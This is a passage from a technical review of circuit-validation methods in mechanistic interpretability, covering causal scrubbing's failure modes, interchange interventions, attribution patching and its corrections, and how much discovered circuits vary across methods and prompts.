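The bracket test assigned functions to components, but none of these hypotheses did. Each step of the stated algorithm passed on whatever it received, so this was effectively path patching. Variengien's causal scrubbing test of the IOI circuit was similar. He ran the circuit's paths on the original prompt and the other attention paths on a prompt with different names. Of these three tests, only the one on brackets could have shown that a researcher had found the right heads but was wrong about what they computed.

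### How a false hypothesis can pass

In *Practical Pitfalls of Causal Scrubbing*, Scheurer, Phil3 and colleagues (2023) tested the method on small programs whose workings they knew. One program added four digits in a fixed order, and they scored a hypothesis for each of the 24 possible orders. The more intermediate sums a hypothesis got wrong, the worse it scored. But they and others found several ways for a bad hypothesis to score well.

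One is to permit too few swaps, since a hypothesis that permits none can't fail. For example, the claim that A stores the number itself gets 100%, although A stores only whether the number is even.

The result also depends on which inputs are used. If the first number were always 1 or 4, "even" and "above 2" would pick out the same inputs, and both hypotheses would get 100%. Sometimes no other input has the properties needed for a swap. Redwood Research gives the example of a text with a certain first name at three given positions and a certain last name at three others, which is probably the only one of its kind on the web. If researchers can write new inputs with the required properties, that would help with both problems.

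A hypothesis may also be true but lack detail. The hypothesis that one component sorts a list will pass whether the component uses quicksort or mergesort. A Redwood researcher replied to Scheurer and colleagues that a hypothesis that specified quicksort's steps would fail on a model that used mergesort. That seems right, so a pass supports a hypothesis only at the level of detail it specifies.

Cancelling errors are more worrying, because they can hide the fact that a hypothesis is false. Scheurer and colleagues built a program that adds up a list whose last entry is +1 or −1, then mistakenly adds 2. The false hypothesis is that the last entry doesn't matter. Half of all random swaps leave that entry unchanged, so the error stays at 2. A quarter turn +1 into −1, making the error 0, and a quarter turn −1 into +1, making it 4. The average error is (2 + 2 + 0 + 4) / 4 = 2, the same as before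 the swaps, so the hypothesis scores 100%.

Measuring the change on each input before averaging would expose this, since the average change is (0 + 0 + 2 + 2) / 4 = 1. A Redwood researcher objected that such a measure also penalises an explanation for failing to reproduce random noise inside the model. This is a fair point if the aim is to explain average performance, but most circuit researchers want to know how the model reaches particular answers, and the stricter measure seems better for that. The Redwood team also suggested looking for the most damaging swaps that a hypothesis permits. Always swapping in +1 gives an average error of 3, which would also reveal the problem.

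Leaving out parts of a circuit can also raise a hypothesis's score. For example, an account of IOI that omits the Negative Name Movers could overstate the Name Movers' effect and appear complete when other parts were missing. Redwood Research proposed letting an adversary add details to a hypothesis and checking whether the score changes. It hadn't worked out how to combine two hypotheses that divide the model in incompatible ways, so the proposal is still more an idea than a procedure.

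### Swaps that should change the answer

Causal scrubbing only makes swaps that should leave the stated algorithm's results alone. Interchange interventions also include swaps that should change the answer. They come from causal abstraction, a theory of when a simple algorithm accurately summarises a more complicated system. Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2025), in *Causal Abstraction*, use it as a common framework for many interpretability methods, including path patching and causal scrubbing. An interchange intervention has four steps:

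1. Choose two inputs, a base and a source.
2. Run the network on the base, with one component's activation taken from the source.
3. Run the stated algorithm on the base, with the matching step's result taken from the source.
4. Check whether the two outputs agree.

Interchange intervention accuracy is the share of swaps on which the network and the algorithm agree. In the even-number example, if the base is 1 and the source is 2, the network outputs "yes" when A's activation is replaced with its value from the source. An algorithm that checks for even numbers also outputs "yes" after the swap, but one that checks for numbers above 2 outputs "no". Over all pairs, the accuracy is 100% for the true hypothesis and 50% for the false one.

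Jenner, Garriga-Alonso and Zverev (2023) showed in *A comparison of causal scrubbing, causal abstractions, and related methods* that neither test is strictly harder to pass than the other.

- An "algorithm" that only stores its inputs passes causal scrubbing, because it permits no swaps. It fails under interchange interventions because it never produces an answer to compare.
- Interchange interventions compare outputs one input at a time, so errors in opposite directions don't cancel.
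- Causal scrubbing can mix more inputs in one run, because it gives each path its own copy. It can therefore expose errors that no swap on the ordinary graph would reveal, but the cost can grow exponentially with the size of the hypothesis.
- Both tests look only at the final output, so both accept invented steps that have no effect on it.

Jenner and colleagues think the methods will probably often agree in practice, but this is a guess. Even if the methods do agree, their results would still depend on the dataset. For example, if the first number in the dataset is always 1 or 4, the "above 2" hypothesis gets a perfect score on both tests.

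The Redwood team had considered swaps that should change the answer, but worried that these could put the model in a state it never reaches on normal inputs, so that a correct explanation might fail. Causal scrubbing has a version of this problem too. A mixture of 51 inputs is hardly a normal state for the bracket model, and some of the lost performance may come from spoofing in Li and Janson's sense.

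### Use since 2022

Redwood Research gave up interpretability work a few months after publishing the method, partly because of these results. Buck Shlegeris, a co-author, later wrote that few people had built on the method. He thought this was because it is awkward to implement, it makes explanations look bad, and the team hadn't persuaded many people that a low score means an explanation is wrong in an important way. He also admitted that he didn't know how to interpret the scores. A score of 50% could mean that an explanation is basically wrong, or that it is mostly right but lacks some details.

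Causal scrubbing has had some successes on toy models, including one explanation of how a small network does modular arithmetic. Examples of its use on language models in 2025 and 2026 are hard to find. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of the field, lists causal scrubbing and interchange interventions as two popular ways to validate circuits, but recent papers seem to cite causal scrubbing much more often than they use it.

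The most relevant recent work used methods other than causal scrubbing to check what the parts of a circuit compute. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) trained small models on Python code while forcing nearly all the weights to be zero, which made the circuits small enough to read. One circuit, which closes a quotation with the right kind of quote mark, has 12 nodes and 9 edges. The researchers scored their circuits with mean ablation and used activation patching by hand to check their descriptions of individual nodes.

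Gao and colleagues also tested one description of a circuit by using it to predict the model's errors. Shlegeris had come to prefer a similar approach, judging explanations by what people can do with them, such as constructing inputs that cause the model to make mistakes. The OpenAI circuit determines how many brackets to close at the end of a list, and it appears to measure nesting depth by averaging an "open bracket" signal over the whole text. If so, a longer list should dilute the signal and make the model close too few brackets. The full model did fail in this way on long lists, as did ordinary dense models of similar ability. Any account in which the signal fades with length would predict the same failure, so the result doesn't show that averaging is the cause. But even a faithful list of the circuit's components wouldn't have predicted the failure.

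## Attribution patching: when a gradient estimate matches real patching

Real patching needs a separate run of the model for each component or edge. That is manageable in GPT-2 small, but Chinchilla 70B has 2.7 billion neuron activations on a single 1,024-token prompt (Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues, 2024, *AtP**). Attribution patching, which Neel Nanda proposed, estimates the effect of patching each one from two forward passes and one backward pass. Most circuit searches in larger models now use it or a variant, so it matters how close its estimates are to the real effects.

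### Replacing a curve with its tangent

Let a be a component's activation on the clean prompt, a′ its activation on the corrupt prompt, and δ = a′ − a. Let M(a) be the output measure, such as the logit difference, as a function of that one activation. Real patching measures

Δ = M(a + δ) − M(a)

Taylor's theorem expands the first term:

M(a + δ) = M(a) + ∇M(a) · δ + ½ δᵀHδ + …

The gradient ∇M(a) gives the rate at which M changes as each entry of the activation changes. H is the matrix of second derivatives, which describe how the gradient itself changes. Attribution patching drops everything after the first-order term:

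estimate = ∇M(a) · δ

Attribution patching saves compute because one backward pass produces the gradients for all components. Edge attribution patching uses the same formula, with δ as the change in the sender's output and the gradient taken at the receiver's input.

The estimate is exact if M is linear in the activation, but it can be badly wrong if M is curved. Suppose an attention head puts weight w = 1/(1 + e⁻ˢ) on "Mary", where s is its attention score for that word, and the logit difference is 4w. On the clean prompt s is 6, and on the corrupt prompt it is −2.

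- Real patching: w falls from 0.998 to 0.119, so the logit difference falls by 3.51.
- Attribution patching: the gradient at s = 6 is 4w(1 − w) = 0.0099, and δ is −8, so the estimated fall is 0.08.

The estimate misses 98% of the effect because attribution patching extrapolates from the gradient at s = 6. The attention weight is saturated there, so close to 1 that a small change in the score hardly changes it.

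The estimate also depends on whether the gradient is computed on the clean or the corrupt prompt. The curve is steep at the corrupt prompt, and the gradient there gives an estimated rise of 3.36 for denoising, close to the true 3.51. The score that looked irrelevant with the clean prompt's gradient therefore looks essential.

### Averaging gradients between the two prompts

*Have Faith in Faithfulness* introduced a correction called EAP-IG, for edge attribution patching with integrated gradients:

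1. Blend the token vectors of the clean and corrupt prompts in several proportions.
2. Run the model on each blend and compute the gradient at each component's input.
3. Average the gradients, and multiply by the difference between the sender's clean and corrupt outputs.

In the saturated example, moving s from −2 to 6 in five equal steps and averaging the gradients measured at the end of each step gives an estimated fall of 3.11. More steps would bring it closer to 3.51. The study used five steps, though three worked about as well. Averaging just the gradients on the clean and corrupt prompts was nearly as good, and worse on only one of six tasks.

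Averaging also makes it possible to use KL divergence as the output measure. On the clean prompt, the model's divergence from itself is at its minimum of zero, so the gradient is also zero and plain attribution patching would score every edge at zero.

But EAP-IG changes the quantity being estimated as well as the accuracy of the estimate, because blending the prompts changes every component at once, while patching changes only one. Suppose the AND and OR gates from earlier are smooth. At a fraction t of the way from the corrupt prompt to the clean one, A and B both equal t. For AND, the output is A × B and the gradient for A is B, which averages ½ as t goes from 0 to 1. For OR, the output is A + B − A × B and the gradient for A is 1 − B, which also averages ½.

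| Output | Effect of noising A | Effect of denoising A | EAP-IG score for A, with many steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| AND | 1 | 0 | ½ |
| OR | 0 | 1 | ½ |
| Sum | 1 | 1 | 1 |

EAP-IG gives partial credit both to components that the behaviour needs together and to components that back each other up. That may be useful for finding a whole circuit, but it means a gap between an EAP-IG score and a real noising effect isn't always an approximation error.

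### Fixing attention and cancellation

Kramár and colleagues kept the single-component question and repaired two specific failures.

The first is saturated attention. To score a query or key, they recompute the attention weights exactly with the corrupt value in place. They multiply the change in the weights by the gradient of the output with respect to the weights, so the linear approximation covers only the part of the model after the attention weights. In the example, the weight changes by −0.878 and the gradient with respect to it is 4, which gives the correct −3.51. Doing this for all queries and keys takes less compute than two forward passes.

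The other failure occurs when a component's direct effect on the output and its indirect effect through later layers have opposite signs and partly cancel, as happens when a later head compensates for an earlier one. Suppose the direct effect is 3 and the indirect effect is −2.5, for a total of 0.5. If the gradient overestimates the size of the indirect effect by 20%, the estimated total is 3 − 3 = 0, and the component appears to have no effect.

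Their remedy, GradDrop, repeats the backward pass once per layer, each time blocking the gradient through that layer, and then averages the absolute values of the resulting estimates. When it blocks the layer that carries the indirect effect, the estimate is 3, so the average can't be zero. In a four-layer model where the indirect effect runs through only one layer, their formula gives the component a score of 1, which is twice the true effect but large enough to keep a search from overlooking the component.

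An overestimate does little harm here because Kramár and colleagues use the estimates to rank components and then actually patch the top ones. In a test on Pythia-12B, most of the improvement for attention came from recomputing the weights. Among MLP components, GradDrop recovered three that stood out. Two had direct effects 5 and 12 times as large as their total effects, as expected from cancellation. The third had no direct effect, so it needs another explanation.

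### Changing the backward pass

Rezaei Jafari, Eberle and colleagues (2025), in *RelP*, take a different approach, called relevance patching or RelP. They keep the formula but replace the gradient with a coefficient from layer-wise relevance propagation, an older technique for tracing a network's output back to its inputs. The forward run stays the same. The backward pass follows different rules:

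- RelP treats the divisor used in normalization as a constant.
- A typical activation function multiplies its input by a factor that depends on the input. RelP treats the factor as a constant.
- Some MLP blocks multiply two signals together. RelP gives each signal half the credit.
- An optional rule treats attention weights as constants.

GELU, the activation function in GPT-2's neurons, maps −0.75 to −0.17 and 0 to 0, so replacing an input of −0.75 with 0 raises the output by 0.17. A gradient estimate predicts almost no change because GELU's tangent at −0.75 is nearly flat. RelP's activation rule instead uses the slope of the line from the origin to the curve at −0.75, which is 0.227, and predicts a change of 0.227 × 0.75 = 0.17. This is exact because the replacement input is zero. For other replacements, the rule gives only an approximation, though often a better one than the gradient.

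With the optional attention rule, RelP misses any effect a component has by changing where a head attends. In the IOI circuit, for example, it misses the S-Inhibition Heads' effect on the Name Movers. Rezaei Jafari and colleagues did not use the rule in their experiments.

They compared both estimates with real patching on 100 pairs of IOI prompts. The table shows the correlations for four of their eight models.

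| Model | Attention, attribution patching | Attention, RelP | MLP, attribution patching | MLP, RelP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 0.979 | 0.962 | 0.195 | 0.992 |
| GPT-2 large | 0.461 | 0.965 | 0.006 | 0.956 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.942 | 0.956 | 0.910 | 0.952 |
| Qwen2 7B | 0.395 | 0.569 | 0.471 | 0.622 |

Attribution patching estimates the effects of real patching well for attention in GPT-2 small but poorly for its MLP blocks. The first MLP block is a known problem because it acts as an extension of the token vectors. RelP is much more accurate for MLP blocks, but neither method does well on Qwen2 7B, the largest model tested.

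If attribution patching closely matches real patching in one model, that doesn't mean it will in another. *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?* (2026) tested it on two models that turn images and instructions into robot actions. The correlation between estimated and real effects was 0.946 in GR00T N1.7 but 0.089 in π0.5. For one type of changed instruction in π0.5, attribution patching predicted the largest positive effect, but the real effect was negative.

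### Where the errors come from

The largest term that attribution patching leaves out is ½ δᵀHδ. Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, asked whether the curvature in this term comes from the patched component's own activation function or from the rest of the network. The curvature of the whole network was 2 to 66 times that of the activation function, and the two were almost uncorrelated (0.04). Correcting only for the activation function made the estimates worse. Zhang and Wang didn't test Kramár and colleagues' treatment of queries and keys, so this result isn't evidence against it.

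They computed the missing term with a second backward pass and added it to the estimate. This correction helps only if the curve is fairly regular. In the saturated example, it raises the estimated fall from 0.08 to 0.39, still far short of the actual 3.51, because the curvature at s = 6 is also tiny. Their multi-step version therefore divides δ into equal parts and corrects the estimate at each one.

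The table shows the average error for the five components with the largest real effects, as a percentage of the range of real effects.

| Model and task | Attribution patching | One-step correction | Five-step correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, IOI | 18.1 | 12.0 | 3.0 |
| Pythia-410M, IOI | 22.3 | 47.5 | 18.0 |
| Gemma 2 2B, factual recall | 51.7 | 43.2 | 40.7 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, IOI | 19.8 | 8.4 | 3.5 |

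Even the five-step correction leaves large errors on factual recall. But attribution patching can select mostly the right components even when its estimates are inaccurate. On IOI in GPT-2, it found 95% of the 20 heads that real patching ranked highest. One head it missed ranked 7th under real patching but 27th under attribution patching, which estimated the head's effect at less than a quarter of its true size.

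Zhang and Wang also varied the source of the replacement values. In GPT-2, Gemma 2 2B and Pythia-1B, their correction removed roughly 78–90% of the error whether those values came from a prompt with a random token changed, came from an unrelated prompt, or were zeros. These similar reductions don't mean that the three kinds of replacement rank the components alike.

Using more prompts won't necessarily fix the estimates. Zhang, Zheng and Wang (2026), in *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements*, found that a component's error tends to recur with the same sign across prompts. Averaging doesn't remove such errors, so two samples of prompts could agree closely on a wrong ranking. In one GPT-2 test, four components accounted for 80% of the total error.

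Because the errors are regular, they can also be partly corrected. The researchers patched some components for real on one set of prompts and used the errors to adjust the average estimates on another set. This cut the error by 75–79% on factual recall in two Qwen models, but raised it by 52% on IOI in one of them. They caution that accurate scores for single components don't guarantee a faithful circuit, because a faithfulness test intervenes on many components together.

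### From accurate scores to faithful circuits

In 2023, Syed, Rager and Conmy were the first to show that attribution patching could find circuits. They applied it to edges, kept the highest-scoring ones, and recovered most of the components in circuits that people had found by hand. The automated method in the title of their paper, *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*, is ACDC. They found that the individual estimates were quite inaccurate, but the overlap with known circuits suggested that the method was sound.

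*Have Faith in Faithfulness* tested that inference on six tasks in GPT-2 small. The study scored every edge by real patching, by edge attribution patching and by EAP-IG, and built circuits from each set of scores. How well the estimates matched real patching depended on the measure:

- EAP-IG scores had a correlation above 0.8 with real patching on every task. Edge attribution patching was lower on all six.
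- The average size of the errors was similar for the two methods.
- Over the full ranking of edges, edge attribution patching was closer to real patching.
- Among roughly the top 50 edges, EAP-IG was closer.

The last result probably matters most for small circuits, since most edges are irrelevant to any one task and their order makes no difference.

The results for faithfulness were different again, and they depended on the task. On IOI, circuits from real patching scores quickly recovered over 80% of the logit difference, while those from both gradient estimates levelled off at about 60%. EAP-IG beat edge attribution patching by about 10 percentage points on "greater than" and by at least 20 on naming a capital's country, and real patching had no clear lead on either task. EAP-IG with KL divergence produced a fully faithful circuit of 2,000 edges for naming the category a word belongs to,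 which neither version of real patching matched.

An estimate can produce a better circuit than the quantity it estimates because real patching scores each edge with the rest of the model intact, whereas the faithfulness test corrupts everything outside the circuit at once. The edges that matter most individually needn't form the best set together. The study also raises a less favorable explanation, that the EAP-IG circuit may score well because it omits heads that hurt performance on the task.

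#### Why high overlap can go with low faithfulness

Subject-verb agreement is the clearest case in which more overlap with the real patching circuit didn't guarantee a working circuit. Above about 250 edges, edge attribution patching circuits overlapped more with the real patching circuit than EAP-IG circuits did. But the edge attribution patching circuits were almost useless until they had 1,000 edges, probably because they lacked one crucial edge, from the token vectors to the first MLP block.

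Overlap gives that edge the same weight as any other, but if the first MLP block receives a corrupt input, so does everything that relies on its output. The problem was worse at 100 and 200 edges, where the circuits contained many components with no incoming edges. Removing those components and everything that depended on them left the circuits empty.

Overlap between two circuits is the same in both directions, but faithfulness depends on which circuit is tested on which task. The circuits for word categories and for capitals had a Jaccard overlap of 0.58 in their components. The category circuit, which was much larger, recovered 61% of the behaviour on capitals, but the capitals circuit recovered only 20% on categories. Across all pairs of tasks, overlap and faithfulness had a correlation of 0.86, though much of that comes from pairs whose circuits share almost everything or almost nothing.

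Accuracy on single components and circuit faithfulness are separate goals for method designers too. The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (MIB; Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025) scores discovery methods by the faithfulness of their circuits. Zhang and Wang report that their correction improves both these scores and the estimates. But they also found that GIM, a gradient method aimed at this kind of edge-level faithfulness, was less accurate than plain attribution patching for single components on 12 of 13 model-task combinations.

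### Two estimates, two circuits

Li and Subramani compared EAP-IG with RelP on five models with 2 to 4 billion parameters and six tasks: addition, Boolean logic, IOI, a multiple-choice question about colours, and easy and hard science questions. For each of 1,000 prompts, they kept the top 10% of heads and MLP blocks. They defined a task's circuit as every component that appeared in at least half of these selections.

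EAP-IG and RelP scores on the same prompt had an average rank correlation of 0.36. Changing the method altered the circuit more than changing the task did. The two methods' circuits for the same task had a Jaccard overlap of 0.23, while circuits for different tasks overlapped by 0.56 with EAP-IG and about 0.38 with RelP.

An overlap of 0.23 is higher than the 0.05 or so expected from two random tenths of a model. It is still low, and differences in circuit size don't explain why. By Li and Subramani's counts, the sizes would have allowed overlaps of about 0.65 or more.

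MLP blocks account for much of the 0.56. On addition, EAP-IG selected at least nine tenths of the MLP blocks in every model, and its circuits in the two Gemma models were 93.5% and 98.5% MLP blocks. Gemma 2 2B has only 26 MLP blocks, so circuits that each include more than 20 of them must overlap heavily, even if the tasks differ. RelP selected more heads in the Gemma models and generally favored later layers.

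Part of the disagreement may come from how Li and Subramani set up the methods. Their RelP uses the optional rule that treats attention weights as constants, so it ignores any effect a component has on where heads attend, which EAP-IG includes. RelP also takes its gradients on the corrupt prompt, so it estimates denoising, while EAP-IG averages gradients over blends of both prompts. Even without approximation error, the two would disagree about AND and OR gates, so the 0.36 can't be attributed to approximation error alone. Real patching could separate approximation error from these differences in setup. For the 234 components of Gemma 2 2B, it would take only one extra run per component for each prompt and direction.

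#### Why the ablation tests agree anyway

Li and Subramani then removed each task's circuit and measured the drop in accuracy on all six tasks, once using zero ablation and once using mean ablation. Across the 180 combinations of model, circuit and task, the two sets of drops had a correlation of 0.97 for both the EAP-IG and the RelP circuits.

The 0.23 compares which components two discovery methods select. The 0.97 compares what happens when two replacement values remove the same components. Suppose one method selects blocks 1 and 2, and another selects blocks 3 and 4:

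| Blocks removed | Fall in accuracy, zeros | Fall in accuracy, means |
|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | 80 points | 76 points |
| 3 and 4 | 20 points | 18 points |

Zero and mean ablation give closely matching results, although the circuits have nothing in common. Li and Subramani used them only to test circuits they had already found, so the 0.97 agreement doesn't show that searching with zeros and searching with means would find the same circuit.

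Some features of the experiment also make a high correlation easier to get. The models' accuracy before ablation ranged from 57% to 100%, which limits how far it can fall on some tasks under either method. Removing a circuit that includes nearly every MLP block will also do great damage, whatever replaces it. The correlations were lower for circuits of single MLP neurons, at 0.86 for EAP-IG and 0.80 for RelP.

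Removing a task's own neuron circuit did more damage than removing another task's, by 27 to 29 points under zero ablation and 31 to 36 points under mean ablation. For component circuits, the difference was 7 points or less. But only about 4% of the neurons selected for a typical prompt belonged to the task's circuit, compared with 78–89% of the components. The two discovery methods overlapped even less on neurons, at 0.16.

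#### What each kind of agreement is about

Agreement between attribution patching and real patching shows that the gradient estimate was accurate. Both methods use the same prompts, replacement values and output measure, so any flaw in those choices affects both. If they disagree about a head, the real patching result takes precedence, because attribution patching is meant to estimate it.

Zero and mean ablation aren't estimates of each other, and either result can be correct when they differ. Their agreement therefore shows that the damage to the model doesn't depend much on losing the components' constant output.

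The ablation results appear to favour EAP-IG over RelP. Li and Subramani compared each circuit with a random set of other components, matched for size and for the mix of heads and MLP blocks. Under zero ablation, removing the EAP-IG circuits lowered accuracy more than removing the random sets did, by an average of 56% of the model's original accuracy. For RelP, the difference was 11%. Under mean ablation, the differences were 59% and 14%. But when a circuit contains nearly every MLP block, too few are left to build a matching random set. The comparison then partly measures the damage from removing MLP blocks in general, and zero and mean ablation would both show the same false advantage for EAP-IG.

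## How much circuits change when the method changes

EAP-IG and RelP chose circuits for the same task that overlapped by only 0.23. How serious this disagreement is depends on how much two random circuits would overlap, how much overlap these two circuits' sizes allow, and how much a single method's circuits vary between runs. Several recent studies provide these comparisons, which change how some of the studies' most striking figures should be interpreted.

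### Measuring the difference between two circuits

Suppose two circuits each contain k edges, chosen at random from a model with N edges. On average they share k²/N edges, so the Jaccard overlap expected by chance is about

(k²/N) / (2k − k²/N) = k / (2N − k)

A difference in circuit size also limits the overlap. If a 10-edge circuit lies inside a 10,000-edge circuit, they share 10 edges out of 10,000, an overlap of 0.001. Two researchers who ranked every edge identically but kept different numbers of edges could get this result. The table uses GPT-2 small's 32,491 edges.

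| Circuit sizes | Overlap expected by chance | Highest possible overlap |
|---|---|---|
| 200 and 200 | 0.003 | 1 |
| 10,000 and 10,000 | 0.18 | 1 |
| 10 and 10,000 | 0.0003 | 0.001 |

An overlap of 0.15 is therefore far above chance for two 200-edge circuits and below chance for two 10,000-edge ones.

Containment is the share of one circuit's edges that the other also has. If the small circuit in the last row lies inside the large one, the large circuit contains 100% of the small one's edges, and the small circuit contains 0.1% of the large one's. Containment also needs to be compared with chance, because the large circuit has 31% of the model's edges and so would contain about 31% of a random set of edges.

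Rank correlation avoids the problem of size by comparing how the methods rank all the edges, so no one has to choose how many to keep. But it gives a lot of weight to edges that hardly matter. If two methods agreed perfectly on the top 50 edges of GPT-2 small and ordered the rest at random, their rank correlation would be close to zero.

One can also compare what circuits do, by running both on the same prompts and counting how often both are right or both are wrong. High agreement may just reflect high accuracy. Two circuits that are each right on 90% of prompts, with unrelated errors, agree on 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 82% of them. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

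κ = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

For these two circuits, κ is 0. If they failed on exactly the same prompts, κ would be 1. If half of each circuit's errors were shared, they would agree on 90% of prompts and κ would be 0.08 / 0.18 = 0.44.

### The same method on new prompts

In *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2026) measured how much circuits vary when only the prompts change. They ran EAP-IG on IOI, subject-verb agreement and "greater than" comparisons, using GPT-2 small and two versions of Llama 3.2 1B. They changed the prompts by paraphrasing them, generating new ones, and bootstrapping. A bootstrap draws a new dataset from the original with replacement, so some prompts appear several times and others not at all.

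| Change in prompts | Average overlap, all models and tasks | GPT-2 small, IOI | Llama 3.2 1B, IOI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bootstrap | 0.56 | 0.67 | 0.39 |
| New prompts | 0.79 | 0.88 | 0.86 |
| Paraphrases | 0.80 | 0.89 | 0.88 |

The bootstrap figures are lower than sampling noise alone would explain, since two bootstrap samples should differ about as much as two fresh samples of the same size. Part of the reason may be that the bootstrap circuits were worse, and there is little reason to expect circuits that don't reproduce the model's behaviour to be stable. On IOI in Llama 3.2 1B, they disagreed with the full model's answer on 66% of prompts, compared with 15% for circuits from newly generated prompts.

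Only part of the variation comes from gradient estimates. When Méloux and colleagues measured edge effects in GPT-2 small by real patching, a typical edge's effect had a standard deviation across prompts of about half its mean. With edge attribution patching, which estimates effects from gradients, the standard deviation was often larger than the mean.

They tentatively suggest calling a circuit stable if its average bootstrap overlap is above 0.8. GPT-2's IOI circuit would fail this test. Its circuit for subject-verb agreement would pass with an overlap of 1.00, but that circuit has only one edge, which can hardly explain how the model handles agreement. They also caution that instability doesn't prove that several circuits are equally good explanations, because more data or better estimates might remove some of the instability. The search of the tiny XOR network did prove this for that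 network.

In *Certified Circuits*, Anani, Lorenz and colleagues (2026) repeat the circuit search many times, deleting prompts at random each time, and keep only the components that nearly every run selects. Changing a prompt can affect only the runs that include it, which lets them bound the effect of changes to the dataset. If each run deletes 90% of the prompts, a component that appears in more than 90% of runs is guaranteed, at a chosen level of statistical confidence, to stay in the circuit after any four insertions, deletions or substitutions in the dataset. On GPT-2 small, the resulting circuits had up to 80% fewer edges with accuracy at least as high. But the guarantee covers only changes to the prompts, so two methods could still produce different certified circuits.

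### Changing one setting at a time

Méloux and colleagues also kept the prompts fixed and changed the method. On IOI in GPT-2 small, three of their seven settings returned the same 20-edge circuit. The table compares each setting's circuit with that 20-edge circuit. The shared-edge counts are calculated from the reported sizes and overlaps.

| Setting | Edges | Overlap with the 20-edge circuit | Shared edges |
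|---|---|---|---|
| EAP-IG, values from corrupt prompts | 20 | 1.00 | 20 |
| EAP-IG, mean values | 20 | 1.00 | 20 |
| EAP-IG, median score across prompts | 20 | 1.00 | 20 |
| EAP-IG, separate mean at each position | 21 | 0.78 | 18 |
| Average of clean and corrupt gradients | 19 | 0.70 | 16 |
| Edge attribution patching | 12 | 0.39 | 9 |
| EAP-IG, blending activations instead of token vectors | 5 | 0.04 | 1 |

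The overlap of 0.39 for edge attribution patching overstates the disagreement, since nine of its 12 edges are in the 20-edge circuit. The disagreement in the last row is real, since four of the five edges are outside the 20-edge circuit. All seven circuits gave a different answer from the full model on 10–14% of prompts, so this measure gave no reason to prefer one over another.

The first two rows give unusually direct evidence on whether different replacement values lead to the same circuit, and there the circuits were identical. In the Llama models, where the reported figures allow a comparison, the two circuits were either identical or the smaller was contained in the larger. For the instruction-tuned model on "greater than", for example, values from corrupt prompts gave 16 edges, all of them among the 28 that mean values gave. The overlap is 0.57, but the two results are consistent about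 which edges matter most. These circuits are tiny, though, and both searches used the same kind of gradient estimate, so the result may not carry over to larger circuits or to real patching.

Changing many settings together produced more varied circuits. Across 330 circuits for the "greater than" task in GPT-2 small, only seven edges appeared in more than 80% of them. But all the circuits were drawn from just 464 of the model's 32,491 edges.

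### 15,840 analyses of one task

Mahale varied seven choices in combination on IOI in GPT-2 small, taking every option from a published implementation and fixing the plan in advance. The motivation was the EU's AI Act, which requires companies to document how high-risk systems reach their decisions. Such a document is of little use if a second competent analyst would write an incompatible one. Mahale therefore turned each circuit into a statement of its size class and main location (early, middle or late layers).

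The plan had 18,480 combinations, but one of the seven objectives for scoring edges crashed every time, leaving 15,840. Of these, 52.3% returned no circuit because none met the required score. Only 0.3% of analyses failed when the measure was comprehensiveness, which scores a circuit by how much damage removing it does, but 78% failed when it was sufficiency, which scores how well the circuit works alone. As a result, more than half of the 7,561 analyses that returned a circuit used comprehensiveness.

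The median overlap between two surviving circuits was 4%, but the circuits varied so much in size that it could not have been much higher. A third of them had 10 edges and more than a quarter had 10,000. Based on Mahale's counts at each size, the median overlap would have been only 5% even if circuits of equal size had been identical and every larger circuit had contained every smaller one.

The average overlap was 0.14, while perfect nesting would have given about 0.29, so the analyses did disagree about which edges belong in the circuit. The average overlap is more informative than the 4% figure, which is a very poor measure of how much they disagreed.

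#### Different statements about the same behaviour

The statements differed in 73.2% of pairs. The table shows how far fixing each choice reduced this.

| Choice | Options | Pairs that differ once this choice is fixed |
|---|---|---|
| Output measure | 4 | 59.4% |
| Ablation method | 7 | 70.1% |
| Objective for scoring edges | 6 | 70.2% |
| Threshold for accepting a circuit | 3 | 70.7% |
| Type of corrupt prompt | 4 | 70.9% |
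| Prompt variant | 2 | 72.3% |
| Random seed, which selects the prompts | 5 | 73.1% |

(Two of the ablation methods don't use corrupt prompts, so the number of combinations is smaller than the product of the options.)

The combination of ablation method and corrupt prompt accounted for 79% of the variation in circuit size, measured on a logarithmic scale. Fixing only the ablation method removes little of that variation because the corrupt prompts still vary, so the 70.1% does not show that the ablation method has little effect.

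Comparing only circuits of the same size made the largest difference. The statements then differed in 27.5% of pairs, compared with 42.3% for random circuits of matching sizes. Mahale takes this as evidence that discovered circuits carry real information, though not enough for a legal filing. But both figures average very different cases, as five of the ten sizes show.

| Edges in circuit | Circuits found | Pairs that differ, discovered circuits | Pairs that differ, random circuits |
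|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2,492 | 45% | 73% |
| 100 | 242 | 58% | 66% |
| 500 | 236 | 43% | 14% |
| 2,000 | 312 | 57% | 0% |
| 10,000 | 2,067 | 0% | 0% |

A random circuit of 1,000 or more edges touches every head and MLP block in the model, so all such circuits produce the same statement. From 500 to 2,000 edges, the discovered circuits therefore differ more often than the random ones, whose agreement is uninformative. At 5,000 and 10,000 edges, the discovered circuits also all produce the same statement. Circuits of these two sizes make up more than a third of the sample, and excluding them would raise the share of pairs with different statements from 27.5% to about 45%. The comparison with random circuits is most useful at 200 edges or fewer, where 34–58% of discovered pairs and 64–73% of random pairs gave different statements.

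These results come from one model and one task. Mahale planned a replication on Pythia-160M but had not run it when the paper appeared in August 2026. The software lacked optimal ablation, so the study doesn't show whether that method would give similar circuits.

### Different circuits that do the same work

Low overlap between circuits might mean that the model has several mechanisms, or only that a search can pick out one mechanism in several ways. Bayat Makou and colleagues tried to distinguish these possibilities by changing the prompts and keeping the method fixed. Each prompt contained a sequence of random words, some unrelated words, and then the start of the same sequence again, and the model had to predict the next word. The words came from one of four frequency bands, from rare to common, or from a mixture of all four. The researchers ran ACDC three times for each of the five conditions,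 with new prompts each time, in five Pythia models of 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters, which produced 75 circuits.

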